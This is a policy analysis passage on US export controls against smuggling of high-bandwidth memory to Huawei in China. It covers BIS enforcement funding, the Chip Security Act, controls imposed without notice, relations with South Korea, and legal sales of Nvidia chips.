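The President's budget request would give BIS $303 million. AI Frontiers urged Congress to approve the request and describes it as a 60% increase, which implies a current budget of about $190 million. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling in 2026 implies that Huawei would have about 400,000 memory stacks. At the Shenzhen broker's price, they would be worth $1.6 billion, more than five times the requested budget.

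Extra staff could visit packaging houses, check unusual orders and follow up tips. Bigger enforcement cases might also change how suppliers weigh the risk. CSIS points out that in every known method of smuggling Nvidia chips, the original seller receives the full price, so only the threat of a fine gives it a financial reason to prevent the trade. The same applies to a memory maker whose stacks end up in decoys. As of December 2024, the largest administrative penalty BIS had imposed was $300 million, against the American company Seagate for supplying Huawei with hard drives made abroad.

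More funding would not let BIS agents inspect a factory in Taiwan or South Korea without the host government's cooperation. Some in Congress also think the U.S. government lacks the will to enforce the rules. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about what the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) calls the administration's "failure to enforce" controls on AI chips.

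Congress is also considering whether technology could replace some inspections. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism, such as location verification or regular audits at the buyer's site. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), negotiators are working on it as part of the annual defence bill, and a final text is expected in December.

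Location checks might help find smuggled Nvidia accelerators, but they would do little about HBM, because neither a loose stack nor a decoy that nobody switches on can transmit its location. Audits could in principle reveal that a buyer no longer has its chips. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, so a dishonest buyer would have time to prepare.

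### New controls without notice

AI Frontiers also recommends that BIS introduce future controls with as little warning as possible. If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, the four-week delay before the HBM ban let 2.3 million to 7 million Samsung stacks into China. Even the lower number is enough for 230,000 Ascend 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield. Epoch AI's estimates happen to attribute the same number of Ascends to all the memory smuggled since then.

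The HBM ban is already in force, so this proposal matters for future controls. For example, if BIS announced a limit on memory in weak chips and gave companies a month to comply, smugglers would have a strong incentive to ship as many decoys as they could before the limit took effect.

Sudden rules are hard on companies whose products are half built or already shipped, although BIS can exempt goods in transit. They also leave no time to win other governments' support. AI Frontiers would still put speed ahead of full agreement with allies. CSIS similarly complains that the United States and its allies update their chip controls about once a year, while Chinese companies respond far faster.

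Besides ending the notice period, the government would have to keep its plans secret while it drafted a rule, because buyers can also act on leaks, as they did in 2024.

### The case against tightening

Stricter controls would also affect lawful trade. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* (2026) warns that stricter checks on final users, intended applications and re-exports could raise Samsung's and SK Hynix's costs and delay shipments. The article discusses the possible effects of the inquiry into Nvidia's sales, which it said on 11 November had not led to any new restrictions.

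This burden looks manageable for the newest memory. A few large companies buy most HBM, and their identities and products are well known. HBM3E is also scarce, so a maker that turns away a suspicious design firm can sell the same stacks to someone else. Refusing a sale would lose the maker more on older memory such as HBM2E, which has fewer other buyers.

Relations with South Korea and Taiwan are a more serious concern. The United States needs help from their customs officers and prosecutors, but both economies depend on selling chips, and China could retaliate against them. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis still call close cooperation with South Korea "critical" because Samsung has sold so much memory to Chinese buyers.

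Seoul may object to US rules less than this suggests. When the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries but not South Korea. US officials told CSIS that the exemption was meant to encourage Seoul to adopt matching controls. CSIS thought Seoul might be content to remain under the US rules, since China would have less reason to punish it for restrictions it had not chosen. The same reasoning could apply to HBM, but relying on US rules would still leave the United States without a Korean law to use against smugglers in Korea.

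Tighter controls could also help Chinese memory makers. Smuggled HBM3E is so expensive that Chinese customers have good reason to buy from CXMT even if its memory is slower, and each smuggled stack that the authorities intercept adds a little to that demand.

China was already trying to replace foreign HBM before the export ban of December 2024. CXMT had reportedly begun buying the equipment to make it that February. The ban created most of China's HBM shortage, and smuggling probably relieves only a small part of it, so closing the remaining channels would not change CXMT's plans much.

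The United States could slow CXMT more effectively by restricting the equipment it can buy. AI Frontiers recommends adding the company to the Entity List, which BIS was reportedly considering in May 2025. Japan has lobbied hard against the listing, according to AI Frontiers, because the equipment maker Tokyo Electron earns 45% of its revenue in China.

### What China has asked for

The smuggling channels supply little compared with what a change in US policy could make available. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that China had asked US officials to relax the HBM controls as part of trade talks. They inferred that memory was China's main constraint, because it had not asked for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

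By one estimate, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all of China's advanced logic capacity, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese memory alone. The higher number is a ceiling, since reaching it would require every advanced production line to make Ascend dies and at least 40 million stacks of HBM, which is scarce. But even a tenth of that number would be more than twice Epoch AI's estimates of the number of smuggled chips.

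Washington does not appear to have agreed to the request, but the talks have affected enforcement. BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies during the talks, and in AI Frontiers' view, diplomacy also led it to shelve the plan to list CXMT.

### Memory inside Nvidia's chips

China can also get memory bandwidth legally, by buying American accelerators with HBM already inside. An H200 has 4.8 TB/s, half as much again as a 910C. The 2026 Ascends that depend on smuggled memory, by Epoch AI's estimates, have a combined bandwidth of:

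150,000 × 3.2 TB/s + 80,000 × 4 TB/s = 800,000 TB/s

About 167,000 H200s or 200,000 of the older H20s would provide the same amount. The H20 sales that Patel and colleagues expected in China would therefore provide more than the decoy trade is thought to have delivered in total.

AI Frontiers argues that the two policies complement each other, because H200 sales give Chinese companies less reason to buy Huawei's chips while strict HBM controls keep Huawei from catching up. Legal sales could also make smuggled memory less attractive. CSIS suggested in 2024 that customers willing to break the rules might prefer a smuggled Nvidia chip to a Huawei chip with smuggled HBM, and a legal Nvidia chip would be better than either.

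That strategy depends on China allowing the purchases and on the United States continuing to approve them. Beijing reportedly told companies in 2024 to buy fewer Nvidia chips, and a buyer who fears losing access to American hardware has reason to keep ordering from Huawei as well. The licences have also become a political issue in Washington. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). If Congress or a later administration stopped those sales, Chinese companies would have to rely more on Huawei, and Korean HBM would become even more valuable to smugglers.
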